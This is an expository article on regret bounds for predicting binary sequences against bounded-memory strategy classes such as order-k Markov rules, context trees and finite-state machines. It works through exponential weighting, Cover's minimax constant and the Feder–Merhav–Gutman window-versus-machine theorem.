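# Regret against bounded-memory prediction strategies

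## Prediction as a repeated game and the meaning of regret

Sequential prediction is the task of forecasting each element of a sequence from the elements before it, such as tomorrow's rain from the weather record or the next bit of a file from the bits already read. Classical statistics treats the sequence as the output of a random process with stable properties, estimates those properties and derives a forecasting rule from the estimates. The theory of individual sequences instead treats the sequence as a fixed string of outcomes and assumes nothing about its origin. Chance, a mechanism or an adversary may have produced the string, so a guarantee must hold for every possible string.

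Without the assumption that a random process generates the outcomes, there is no expected loss to minimise and so no obvious baseline, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. Worst-case loss is no substitute, because in the worst case no method does better than random guessing. The forecaster's performance is instead measured against a comparison class, which is a set of prediction strategies (many sources call them "experts"). Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the strategy in the class that did best on the actual sequence. Much of the theory concerns classes whose strategies have bounded memory, such as those that predict from only the last few outcomes.

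In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995) give an intuition for why small regret is possible even when small loss is not. Most binary sequences look random to the forecaster and to every strategy in the class, provided there are not too many strategies, so none of them predicts much better than the forecaster. The difficult sequences have some structure that one of the strategies exploits, and on those the forecaster has to notice quickly which strategy is doing well and match it.

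### The game, round by round

In the simplest version the outcomes are bits, and the game lasts $n$ rounds. Round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The forecaster, having seen $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$, announces a number $p_t$ between 0 and 1, the probability with which it predicts a 1.
2. The outcome $y_t$, a 0 or a 1, appears.
3. The forecaster pays $|p_t-y_t|$, and every strategy in the comparison class pays the same charge on its own number.

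This charge is the absolute loss. Suppose the forecaster has to commit to a bit, and tosses a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability $p_t$. Then $|p_t-y_t|$ is exactly the probability that the bit is wrong, and the total over $n$ rounds is the expected number of errors. (Other charges are possible, among them the log loss of data compression, and they change the achievable rates.)

A strategy $f$ is a list of functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$, where $f_t$ turns the past $y^{t-1}=(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$ into a number in $[0,1]$. Its total loss is

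$$L_f(y^n)=\sum_{t=1}^n |f_t(y^{t-1})-y_t| .$$

Write $\hat L(y^n)$ for the forecaster's total loss, computed in the same way from $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The regret against a class $\mathcal F$ on the sequence $y^n$ is then

$$\hat L(y^n)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}L_f(y^n),$$

and the minimax regret is the smallest value that some forecaster can guarantee whatever the sequence:

$$V_n(\mathcal F)=\min_{\text{forecasters}}\;\max_{y^n\in\{0,1\}^n}\Big(\hat L(y^n)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}L_f(y^n)\Big).$$

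The forecaster is chosen first, so the sequence can be the worst one for it, and the best strategy is chosen last, with knowledge of the whole sequence. If $V_n(\mathcal F)$ still grows more slowly than $n$, the forecaster's error rate is, in the limit, no worse than that of the best strategy in the class. Regret can be negative on a particular sequence because the forecaster need not belong to the class.

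### What the class leaves out

The significance of a regret bound depends on the class of strategies used for comparison. The simplest are constant strategies, which predict the same number in every round. Static strategies are slightly more general. Their predictions are fixed before the game and may vary from round to round, but do not depend on the outcomes. More complex strategies use past outcomes. These include order-$k$ rules, which use the last $k$ outcomes, and finite-state machines.

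On the sequence 010101…, a constant forecast $q$ has loss $q$ on every 0 and $1-q$ on every 1, so its average loss is 1/2 per round for any $q$. A forecaster that always announces 1/2 therefore has zero regret against the constants, but it misses a simple pattern: the rule "predict the opposite of the last bit" makes no error after the first round.

The static strategy 0, 1, 0, 1, … also predicts this sequence perfectly, but it fails if the pattern slips even once. If a 1 repeats in the fifth place, as in 01011010…, the static strategy is wrong in every round from the fifth onwards, while the rule that looks at the last bit is wrong only in the fifth. A static class would need a separate strategy for each place where the slip might happen to do as well as this one rule, which only has to remember the previous outcome.

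### Why the forecaster must hedge, and hedge smoothly

Any deterministic forecaster that may announce only 0 or 1 can be wrong in every round. Rakhlin and Li (2015) note in *Prediction of Individual Sequences* that each outcome can simply be chosen as the opposite of the forecaster's prediction. One of the two constants "always 0" and "always 1" errs at most $n/2$ times on that same sequence of $n$ outcomes, so the forecaster's regret is at least $n/2$.

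Some randomness is therefore necessary, but randomizing only to break ties helps little. A natural way to compete with the constants is to predict whichever bit has been more frequent so far and toss a fair coin when the counts are equal. On 010101…, the counts are equal before every odd round, and the coin is wrong half the time. Before every even round the zeros lead by one, so the rule predicts 0 and is wrong. It errs in 75% of rounds on average, against 50% for the best constant, which gives a regret of $n/4$.

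Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, who give this example, trace the failure to a discontinuity. The majority rule jumps from 0 to 1 as the fraction of ones passes 1/2, and the alternating sequence keeps the fraction hovering at precisely that point. Their remedy is a ramp. Let $a$ be the fraction of ones so far, adjusted slightly to $(\text{ones}+1)/(t+2)$ after $t$ outcomes. The forecaster announces 0 if $a$ is below $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, 1 if $a$ is above $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and in between

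$$p=\frac12+\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Big(a-\frac12\Big).$$

The width $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. On the alternating sequence, a lead of one zero now moves $a$ only $1/(2(t+2))$ away from 1/2, so the chance of error in an even round exceeds one half by an amount of order $1/\sqrt t$. Over $n$ rounds, these excesses add up to a regret of order $\sqrt n$, compared with $n/4$ for the majority rule.

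Feder and colleagues show that, among all sequences with given numbers of zeros and ones, their forecaster does worst on the one that alternates 0101…01 and then repeats whatever is left of the more frequent bit. A bound on the loss for that sequence therefore holds for all sequences with the same counts, and the excess error rate over the best constant prediction is of order $1/\sqrt n$. With a ramp of fixed width, the error rate converges faster, at a rate of $(\log n)/n$, but to a value slightly above that of the best constant prediction.

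### Exponential weights

The ramp is built for constants. For an arbitrary finite class of $N$ strategies there is a general method, exponential weighting, which goes back to work by Vovk and by Littlestone and Warmuth around 1990. The forecaster gives each strategy a weight that falls exponentially with its past loss, and announces the weighted average of their predictions:

$$p_t=\frac{\sum_{f}e^{-\eta L_f(y^{t-1})}\,f_t(y^{t-1})}{\sum_{f}e^{-\eta L_f(y^{t-1})}} .$$

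The parameter $\eta>0$ sets how fast a strategy loses influence, since each unit of loss multiplies its weight by $e^{-\eta}$. Unlike the majority rule, the average varies smoothly with the past losses.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, give a proof that fits in a few lines. It follows the total weight $W_t=\sum_f e^{-\eta L_f(y^{t-1})}$, which starts at $W_1=N$. At the end the total is at least as large as the weight of the best strategy alone, so

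$$\ln\frac{W_{n+1}}{W_1}\;\ge\;-\eta\min_f L_f(y^n)-\ln N .$$

For the other direction, consider a single round. The ratio $W_{t+1}/W_t$ is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where $X$ is the loss in round $t$ of a strategy drawn at random in proportion to its weight. Hoeffding's inequality, for any random $X$ between 0 and 1, states that $\ln \mathbb E\,e^{-\eta X}\le-\eta\,\mathbb E X+\eta^2/8$. Because $y_t$ is either 0 or 1, the average of the strategies' losses equals the loss of their average prediction, so $\mathbb E X=|p_t-y_t|$. Summing over the rounds gives

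$$\ln\frac{W_{n+1}}{W_1}\;\le\;-\eta\hat L(y^n)+\frac{\eta^2 n}{8}.$$

Put the two inequalities together and divide by $\eta$:

$$\hat L(y^n)-\min_f L_f(y^n)\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

Increasing $\eta$ reduces the first term but increases the second. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/n}$ balances them and gives a bound of $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln N}$.

The argument holds wherever the sequence comes from and however the strategies compute their predictions. The bound depends on the number of strategies only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the class gets larger. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 186 excess errors against a thousand strategies and about 263 against a million. Running time grows much faster, because the plain version of the algorithm keeps a separate weight for each strategy.

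Tuning $\eta$ requires the length $n$, which the forecaster may not know in advance. Letting $\eta$ fall over time as $\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ removes this requirement and at most doubles the bound, apart from an additive $\sqrt{(\ln N)/8}$. The class can also be infinite if the initial weights are unequal. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) applies exponential weights to an infinite list of programs, adding them one after another, and still gets regret against each program that grows more slowly than $n$.

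Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, for the hardest classes of $N$ strategies, no forecaster can improve the constant in the regret bound $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln N}$ as $n$ and $N$ grow. For a particular class, though, the bound may be far too high. If two strategies agree in every round except one, the forecaster can copy them wherever they agree and announce 1/2 in the remaining round, and its regret is never more than 1/2. The number of strategies therefore gives only an upper bound on the regret, and the true value also depends on how much their predictions differ.

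### The exact price of competing with two constants

For the class that contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the exact answer is available. (Adding every other constant changes nothing. The loss of the constant $q$ is $1-q$ times the loss of "always 0" plus $q$ times the loss of "always 1", and this is never below the smaller of the two.) Exponential weights guarantee a regret of at most $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln 2}$, about $0.589\sqrt n$. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the minimax regret is smaller:

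$$\frac{V_n}{\sqrt n}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399 .$$

That is about 4 extra errors in 100 rounds and about 40 in 10,000.

The proof of the lower bound assumes that the outcomes are independent flips of a fair coin. Every forecaster then makes $n/2$ errors on average. The better of the two constant predictions, chosen afterwards, errs only when the rarer bit occurs, so its number of errors is $n/2$ minus the distance between the number of ones and $n/2$. That distance averages about $0.399\sqrt n$. This is the forecaster's average regret over all sequences, so its regret on some sequence must be at least this large.

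There is a forecaster that attains this value. For two constants, the forecaster in round $t$ leaves out the current round, fills in all later rounds with imaginary fair coin flips, and predicts the probability that ones will outnumber zeros, counting a tie as one half. This is another smoothed majority rule, and its regret is the same on every sequence, including 000…0 and 0101….

Rakhlin and Li generalize this reasoning. Let $\varphi(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ be a target error rate that can vary between sequences, and suppose that flipping one bit changes it by at most $1/n$. Some randomized forecaster meets the target on every sequence if and only if the average of $\varphi$ over all $2^n$ sequences is at least 1/2. The coin-flip argument shows that this condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because the forecaster can work backwards from the last round and choose each $p_t$ so that it is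 equally well placed to meet the target whether the next bit is 0 or 1. The bound on single flips ensures that this $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1.

A forecaster that errs less than half the time on lopsided sequences must err more than half the time on some others. Against the two constant strategies, it minimizes its worst-case regret by exceeding the better constant's error rate by about $0.4/\sqrt n$ on every sequence. A richer class requires low error on more sequences, which increases this excess. For static classes, the coin-flip average gives the minimax regret exactly. When strategies depend on the past, changing a single bit can alter many of their later predictions, so the condition on flips may fail, and in general the coin-flip average is only a lower bound.

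Most of these ideas are older than the vocabulary now used for them. Blackwell already sought reliability against all possible sequences in *The prediction of sequences* (2003), which first circulated as a RAND Corporation memorandum in October 1955. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) supplied a theorem from which forecasters with vanishing regret per round follow. In 1957 James Hannan, a statistician, treated repeated games in general. A Hannan strategy, as Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) describe it in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, plays a smoothed best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. Without the smoothing, it corresponds to the majority rule that fails on 010101…. Hannan had been an army weather forecaster, and recalled that at one point the forecasts came from searching the records for days like the present one and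 predicting what had usually followed, which is effectively prediction from a context. Cover's exact constant came eight years after Hannan's paper. Few people outside Hannan's circle knew the details of that paper, perhaps because of its cryptic style, and Gilliland and Ramamoorthi count the 1992 forecaster of Feder and colleagues among its unrecognised rediscoveries. The 1992 work added a far more demanding benchmark, because its forecasters compete with every predictor that has a finite number of states.

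## Fixed windows, context trees and finite-state machines

A strategy with bounded memory uses the past outcomes to sort each round into one of finitely many bins, and makes the same prediction for every round in a bin. For example, a rule that uses only the last outcome has one bin for rounds that follow a 0 and another for rounds that follow a 1. Order-$k$ Markov rules, context trees and finite-state machines differ in how they sort the rounds.

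For any given sorting, the best predictions in hindsight are easy to find. Within a bin the strategy is a constant, and no constant beats the better of "always 0" and "always 1", so the best choice is the more frequent outcome in the bin. If bin $b$ contains $N(b,0)$ rounds with outcome 0 and $N(b,1)$ rounds with outcome 1, the total loss is

$$\sum_b \min\{N(b,0),\,N(b,1)\}.$$

The forecaster has to randomize, but the strategies it competes with gain nothing from randomizing, so counting the deterministic ones is enough.

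### Definitions and counts

An order-$k$ Markov rule has one bin for each string of $k$ outcomes, and the last $k$ outcomes determine the current round's bin. There are $2^k$ such strings and two possible predictions for each, which gives $2^{2^k}$ deterministic rules. With $m$ possible outcomes, the number is $m^{m^k}$. Fewer than $k$ outcomes precede each of the first $k$ rounds, so these rounds need a convention. Feder and colleagues treat the end of the sequence as if it came just before the beginning, while Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, count no loss in those rounds. The choice changes the total loss by at most $k$.

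A context-tree strategy reads further back after some outcomes than after others. Ziv and Merhav's *On Context-Tree Prediction of Individual Sequences* defines a context tree as a binary tree in which every node has either two children or none. Before each prediction, the strategy starts at the root and reads backwards from the latest outcome, taking the branch that matches each outcome until it reaches a leaf. The string it has read is the context. One such tree has the contexts 1, 00, 010 and 110, with the latest outcome written last. The strategy stops reading after a 1 and reads one or two more outcomes after a 0. With a tree of $L$ leaves, it reads at most $L-1$ outcomes. The number of tree shapes with $L$ leaves is the Catalan number $\frac1L\binom{2L-2}{L-1}$, and each shape allows $2^L$ assignments of predictions to leaves.

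A finite-state predictor with $S$ states predicts $f(s_t)$ when it is in state $s_t$, then moves to state $s_{t+1}=g(s_t,y_t)$ after the outcome $y_t$. The next-state function $g$ assigns one of $S$ successors to each of the $2S$ pairs of state and outcome, so there are $S^{2S}$ next-state functions, each of which can be paired with any of $2^S$ output functions $f$.

| Number of bins | Order-$k$ rules | Context trees with predictions | Machines with predictions |
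|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ($k=1$) | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 ($k=2$) | 16 | 80 | 1,048,576 |
| 8 ($k=3$) | 256 | 109,824 | about $7\times10^{16}$ |
| 16 ($k=4$) | 65,536 | about $6\times10^{11}$ | about $2\times10^{43}$ |

These are counts of descriptions, and some descriptions give the same strategy (two machines may differ only in how their states are numbered). The exponential-weights bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, so the differences between the columns affect the bound less than the raw counts suggest. In the last row, the base-2 logarithms are 16, about 39 and 144.

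### Which class contains which

Every order-$k$ rule is a machine with $2^k$ states. The state is the window, and each new outcome pushes the oldest one out. The rule is also a context tree whose $2^k$ leaves all lie at depth $k$. Conversely, a tree with $L$ leaves is an order-$(L-1)$ rule that usually uses only part of its window.

A tree with $L$ contexts is not always a machine with $L$ states because, as Ziv and Merhav point out, the current context and the next outcome do not always determine the next context. In the tree above, a 0 after the context 1 leads to either 010 or 110, depending on the outcome before the 1, which the context does not include. A machine that makes the same predictions has to split that context into 01 and 11, so it needs five states for four contexts.

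Finite-state machines can also make predictions that no fixed window can reproduce. One example is a two-state machine that switches state at every 1, stays put at every 0, and predicts differently in each state. Its state gives the parity of the number of 1s since the start of the game. Changing the first outcome changes every later state, so no window, however long, determines the machine's predictions. No class of order-$k$ rules therefore contains all the two-state machines, although there are only 64 of them, counted as in the table.

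### Runs of even length

How many errors this causes depends on the sequence. A standard test case is the even process, a random source that produces 1s only in runs of even length. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2010) describes it with two states. In the even state, the source emits a 0 with probability $p$ and stays there, or emits a 1 and moves to the odd state. In the odd state, it always emits a 1 and returns to the even state. A typical stretch is 0110011110110.

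A two-state machine with the same transitions tracks the parity of the current run of 1s. An order-$k$ rule can usually determine the parity too, because any 0 in its window marks the start of a run. It fails only when the last $k$ outcomes were all 1s, since the run may have begun any number of rounds earlier. This remains possible however large $k$ is, so no finite-order Markov model generates the process, as *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) notes.

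If a fair coin decides the outcome in the even state, so that $p=1/2$, the gap is zero for every $k$. The source then spends two thirds of the rounds in the even state and one third in the odd state. The machine errs half the time in the even state and never in the odd one, so its error rate is 1/3. Always predicting 1 also has an error rate of 1/3, because a third of the outcomes are 0s. Tracking the parity doesn't help because both predictions are equally good in the even state, so the machine can predict 1 in both states without raising its error rate.

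Under log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the strategy gave to the actual outcome), the parity does matter with fair coins, because the strategy should give a certain 1 a different probability from a 1 that has an even chance. The machine loses 2/3 of a bit per outcome on average, while the best constant prediction loses 0.918 bits. This excess of about a quarter of a bit halves with every two outcomes added to the window. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) gives the general form of the excess for this process, a sum of decaying exponentials that vanishes only in the limit.

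There is a gap in the number of errors only if the even state emits 0 more often than 1. Let $p=2/3$. The source is then in the even state in three quarters of the rounds. The machine predicts 0 there and 1 in the odd state, so it errs in $\frac34\cdot\frac13=\frac14$ of all rounds, while always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 errs in half of them.

For a window of even length $k=2j$, the only difficult rounds are those that follow $k$ straight 1s. Every pair of 1s requires one choice of probability 1/3, so the source is in the even state after such a window in a fraction $\frac34 3^{-j}$ of all rounds, and in the odd state in a fraction $\frac14 3^{-j}$. Adding up what happens next, a 0 and a 1 are equally frequent, at $\frac12 3^{-j}$ each. The order-$k$ rule therefore errs in a fraction $\frac12 3^{-j}$ whatever it predicts after this window. The machine errs in only half as many of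 these rounds, and everywhere else the two agree. The same calculation for odd $k$ gives the gap of the next even number, so the best order-$k$ rule has the error rate

$$\frac14+\frac14\,3^{-\lceil k/2\rceil}.$$

The error rate is 1/3 for a window of one or two outcomes, 0.278 for three or four, and 0.251 for ten. A context tree gets the same error rates with far fewer contexts, because only the number of 1s since the last 0 matters here. It needs only the contexts 0, 01, 011 and so on, the last being $k$ straight 1s. For $k=10$ that makes 11 contexts, compared with 1,024 for the full window.

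*Many Roads to Synchrony* (2010) enumerates 1,132,613 six-state binary sources in which some finite string of outcomes reveals the state and all permitted transitions from a state are equally likely. In 98% of them, as in the even process, no window of fixed length always determines the probabilities of the next outcome. Travers and Crutchfield prove that whenever some finite string reveals the state, the probability that $k$ outcomes fail to reveal the state falls exponentially in $k$. This is because every state has some path to the revealing string, so each further block of outcomes has at least a fixed chance of containing it.

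### Every machine is close to a window

An individual sequence need not come from any such source, and it could have been chosen to make windows look bad. Feder and colleagues prove that even then the damage is limited. Write $\mu_k(y^n)$ for the error fraction of the best order-$k$ rule on the sequence $y^n$, and $\pi_S(y^n)$ for that of the best machine with $S$ states. Then, for all $k$ and $S$ and every binary sequence,

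$$\mu_k(y^n)\;\le\;\pi_S(y^n)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln S}{2(k+1)}}.$$

This covers even the machine that records the parity of all the 1s since the start, although no window contains that parity. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) gives an intuition for a similar result about random sources. If information about the distant past would have improved a prediction a lot, then the outcome that follows is evidence about the distant past, and that outcome is now in the window. A machine with $S$ states holds at most $\log_2 S$ bits about the past, so the window can predict much worse than the machine only a limited number of times before it contains roughly what the machine had stored.

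The proof starts with the notion of refinement. One machine refines another if the first machine's state always determines the second's, so that the first machine's bins are pieces of the second's. Refining a machine never increases the number of errors. Suppose a bin contains 60 zeros and 40 ones, so that predicting the majority bit makes 40 errors. If the refinement splits it into a piece with 50 zeros and 10 ones and another with 10 zeros and 30 ones, 20 errors remain. In general, if one piece has $a$ zeros and $b$ ones and the other has $c$ zeros and $d$ ones, then $\min\{a+c,\,b+d\}\ge\min\{a,b\}+\min\{c,d\}$.

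Now take any machine with $S$ states and any $j$ from 0 to $k$, and build a new machine whose state consists of the old machine's state $j$ rounds ago together with the $j$ outcomes since then. Running the old machine forward through those outcomes gives its present state, so the new machine refines it. The new machine also refines the order-$j$ window, which is part of its state. Let $\pi$ be the error fraction of the old machine and $\tilde\pi_j$ that of the new one. Then $\tilde\pi_j\le\pi$. Since a longer window refines a shorter one, $\mu_k\le\mu_j$ as well, and so

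$$\mu_k-\pi\;\le\;\mu_j-\tilde\pi_j\qquad\text{for every } j\le k.$$

The right-hand side is the number of errors, per round, that the state of $j$ rounds ago saves a strategy that already has the last $j$ outcomes. An entropy gap bounds it. Treat the frequencies in the sequence as probabilities, and let $\Delta_j$ be the entropy of the next outcome given the last $j$ outcomes, minus its entropy given those outcomes and the state before them, both with natural logarithms. Consider one window, after which a fraction $q$ of the outcomes are 1s. The old state splits these rounds into pieces, with fractions $p_s$ of 1s. The error fraction in a piece is $\min\{p_s,1-p_s\}$, which differs from $\min\{q,1-q\}$ by at most $|p_s-q|$. Pinsker's inequality states that

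$$p_s\ln\frac{p_s}{q}+(1-p_s)\ln\frac{1-p_s}{1-q}\;\ge\;2(p_s-q)^2 .$$

The average of the left-hand side over all pieces and windows is $\Delta_j$. The average of $(p_s-q)^2$ is therefore at most $\Delta_j/2$, so the average of $|p_s-q|$ is at most $\sqrt{\Delta_j/2}$. Hence $\mu_j-\tilde\pi_j\le\sqrt{\Delta_j/2}$.

The gap $\mu_k-\pi$ is below each of these $k+1$ square roots and hence below their average. Because the square root is concave, the average of the roots is at most the root of the average:

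$$\mu_k-\pi\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_0+\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_k}{2(k+1)}}.$$

It remains to bound the sum. By the chain rule, the entropies of successive outcomes, each conditional on the ones before it, add up to the entropy of the whole block. So $\Delta_0+\dots+\Delta_k$ is the entropy of a block of $k+1$ outcomes minus its entropy given the state at its start. This difference is the information that the state provides about the block, so it cannot exceed the entropy of the state, which is at most $\ln S$. This bound does not depend on the window length, while the denominator grows with it, so the theorem follows.

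The chain rule requires the frequencies of shorter and longer blocks to be consistent, so Feder and colleagues join the end of the sequence to its beginning. The machine's states may not match across the join, but this disturbs at most $k$ rounds and adds at most $k/n$ to the gap, which is negligible for a long sequence.

Sagan and Weissman apply the same argument to log loss, where the losses are already entropies, so Pinsker's inequality is unnecessary. The gap is then at most $(\log S)/(k+1)$, with no square root. For two-state machines, a window of 99 outcomes is enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 under log loss measured in bits, while the same guarantee when counting errors requires a window of 3,465.

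### How good the bound is

For $S=2$ the bound can be set against the even process with $p=2/3$.

| Window length $k$ | Bound on the gap | Gap on the even process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.128 | 0.000004 |
| 100 | 0.059 | below $10^{-24}$ |

The bound is very loose on this source, but no exponentially small bound holds in general. A counterexample is another two-state source, which Travers and Crutchfield call the alternating biased coins process. Let the probability of a 1 be $\frac12+\delta$ in odd rounds and $\frac12-\delta$ in even rounds. A machine that switches state every round, whatever the outcome, errs at the rate $\frac12-\delta$. An order-$k$ rule has no access to the round number and must infer the next coin from the last $k$ outcomes, which never determine it with certainty. If the rule picks the wrong coin with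 probability $r$, its error rate is $\frac12-\delta+2\delta r$, so the gap is $2\delta r$.

The gap is largest at an intermediate bias, $\delta\approx0.38/\sqrt k$, because a strong bias makes the coins easy to tell apart and with a very weak one the mistake adds little loss. At this bias, the normal approximation gives $r$ of about 0.23 and a gap of about $0.17/\sqrt k$. For a window of 100 outcomes, the gap is 0.017 and the bound is 0.059. So the square root in the theorem is unavoidable even for two states, and only the constant could be improved. This worst-case bias depends on $k$. For coins with a fixed bias, the gap again falls exponentially as the window grows.

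Results on random sources support the dependence on the number of states. Sharan and colleagues show that for a source with $S$ hidden states, predictions from a window of the last $(\log S)/\varepsilon$ outcomes can come within an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ (the expected excess log loss) of predictions made with knowledge of the source and its entire past. They also construct sources that require a window this long, up to a constant factor. Their lower bound concerns distances between probabilities, so it does not directly determine how many more errors a window predictor must make than a large machine in the worst case.

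The theorem needs a window of 1,381 outcomes to guarantee coming within 0.05 of every machine with 1,000 states. No real sequence is long enough to fill the resulting $2^{1381}$ contexts, so for large machines the theorem is more useful as an asymptotic result.

### Finite-state predictability

For an infinite sequence $y$, Feder and colleagues define the finite-state predictability as

$$\pi(y)=\lim_{S\to\infty}\;\limsup_{n\to\infty}\;\pi_S(y^n).$$

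Finite-state predictability is the error fraction that finite-state machines can approach in the long run. It lies between 0, for a perfectly predictable sequence, and 1/2. The definition uses an upper limit over $n$ because the error fraction may fluctuate forever, and the upper limit picks out the worst level that keeps recurring. The limit over $n$ must be taken before the number of states $S$ grows. For a fixed $n$, a machine with $n$ states can store the whole sequence and make no errors, so letting $S$ grow first would make every sequence perfectly predictable. Ziv and Merhav stress that the definition therefore describes sequences much longer than the number of states.

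Markov predictability, $\mu(y)$, is defined like $\pi(y)$, but with order-$k$ rules in place of machines and $k\to\infty$ in place of $S\to\infty$. It equals $\pi(y)$ for every sequence. Since an order-$k$ rule is a machine with $2^k$ states, $\pi(y)\le\mu(y)$. For the converse, taking $n\to\infty$ in the theorem with $S$ and $k$ fixed removes the $k/n$ from the join. Taking $k\to\infty$ then sends the square root to zero, so $\mu(y)$ is at most the limiting error fraction of the best $S$-state machines. This holds for every $S$, hence $\mu(y)\le\pi(y)$. Context trees have the same limit, because they include the order-$k$ rules and each tree is an order-$k$ rule for some $k$. *Universal Schemes for Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences* (Merhav and Feder, 1993) extends the near-equivalence of long windows and machines to a family of other loss functions.

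To match every finite-state machine, a forecaster can therefore use only windows and lengthen them slowly, which adds regret that rises with the number of contexts. Feder and colleagues first give a more direct construction, which runs all $S^{2S}$ next-state functions side by side and treats the list of their states as a single state. For $S=2$, this combines 16 machines into one with at most 65,536 states, which does at least as well as any two-state machine. A window of 16 outcomes has as many contexts, but the theorem guarantees only that its gap is at most 0.14. For $S=3$, however, the combined machine may need $3^{729}$ states. Its design also requires knowing $S$ in advance, whereas a single family of growing windows eventually works for every $S$.

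The definition has its origin in data compression. *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (2024) traces it to Ziv and Lempel's finite-state compressibility, by way of a study of gambling with finite-state machines a year earlier. Compressibility $\rho$ is the limiting number of bits per outcome that such machines need to encode a binary sequence, and Feder and colleagues show that it constrains predictability without determining it:

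$$h^{-1}(\rho)\;\le\;\pi\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{2},$$

where $h(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $a$, and $h^{-1}$ is its inverse for $a$ between 0 and 1/2. The even process with fair coins sits at the upper end, with $\rho=2/3$ and $\pi=1/3$, because each of its states is either perfectly predictable or a fair coin. Independent tosses of a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.174 sit at the lower end. They also compress to two thirds of a bit per outcome, but a predictor errs on only 17.4% of them, roughly half as often.

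## The regret against the best order-k rule

Exponential weights applies directly to the $2^{2^k}$ deterministic order-$k$ rules. The logarithm of the class size is $2^k\ln 2$, and the general bound $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln N}$ becomes

$$\hat L(y^n)-\min_{f}L_f(y^n)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,2^k n}\;\approx\;0.589\sqrt{2^k n},$$

where the minimum runs over all order-$k$ rules. The logarithm strips off one of the two exponentials and leaves the number of contexts, $2^k$. Each further outcome in the window therefore multiplies the bound by $\sqrt2$.

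Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi put $k$ arbitrary bits in front of the sequence so that the first $k$ rounds have a full context. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven, 2016) uses the same class as an example and puts $k$ zeros there.

The plain algorithm is computationally impractical because for $k=10$ it would have to store $2^{1024}$ weights, a number with 309 digits. But almost all of this work is unnecessary because the class contains every possible assignment of predictions to contexts.

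### Two counters per context

Let $N(c,0)$ and $N(c,1)$ be the numbers of 0s and 1s that have so far followed the context $c$. A rule that predicts 1 in context $c$ has made one error there for every 0, and a rule that predicts 0 has made one for every 1. The total loss of a rule $f$ is the sum of its errors in the separate contexts, so its weight is a product with one factor for each context:

$$e^{-\eta L_f}=\prod_c e^{-\eta N(c,\,1-f(c))}.$$

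Choosing a rule means choosing one bit $f(c)$ for every context, with no constraint between the choices. The sum of the weights over all rules is therefore a product of small sums:

$$\sum_f e^{-\eta L_f}=\prod_c\left(e^{-\eta N(c,0)}+e^{-\eta N(c,1)}\right).$$

For $k=1$ there are two contexts, and multiplying out the two brackets gives four terms, which are the weights of the four rules.

The forecast is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules predicting 1 in the current context $c$. Restricting the sum to those rules changes only the bracket for $c$, from which the term $e^{-\eta N(c,1)}$ drops out. All other brackets appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so that

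$$p_t=\frac{e^{-\eta N(c,0)}}{e^{-\eta N(c,0)}+e^{-\eta N(c,1)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta x}},\qquad x=N(c,1)-N(c,0).$$

Two counters per context are enough to compute this, though a single counter for the lead $x$ would also work. With two per context, $k=10$ requires 2,048 counters, and the forecaster reads and updates only the current context's pair in each round. The forecasts are exactly those of the algorithm with $2^{1024}$ weights, so the same regret bound holds.

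The formula is another smoothed majority rule, and $\eta=\sqrt{8\cdot 2^k\ln 2/n}$ determines how steep it is. With $n=10{,}000$ and $k=3$, $\eta$ is about 0.067. If sixty 1s and forty 0s have followed a context, the forecaster announces a 1 with probability 0.79. If 1s lead by only two, the probability is 0.53. With $k=10$, each context comes up about ten times on average, so the forecaster has to react sooner. In this case $\eta$ is about 0.75, and a lead of two gives a probability of 0.82.

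The factorization fails for a class that allows only some combinations of predictions across contexts. For example, the rules that predict 1 in at most three contexts form a smaller class, and the logarithm of its size is smaller too. But the choice in one context limits the choices in the others, so the sum no longer factors into separate brackets.

### One forecaster per context

Feder and colleagues reach the same rate with a different argument. The best order-$k$ rule uses the better of two constant predictions in each context, so the forecaster faces $2^k$ separate copies of the problem of competing with "always 0" and "always 1". It can run a small forecaster for each context and use it only in the rounds where that context occurs.

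Suppose context $c$ comes up $n_c$ times. Exponential weights with $\eta$ tuned to $n_c$ has a regret of at most $\sqrt{(n_c/2)\ln 2}$ in those rounds. The average of the $n_c$ is $n/2^k$, so Jensen's inequality for the concave square root gives

$$\sum_c\sqrt{n_c}\;\le\;2^k\sqrt{\frac{n}{2^k}}=\sqrt{2^k n}.$$

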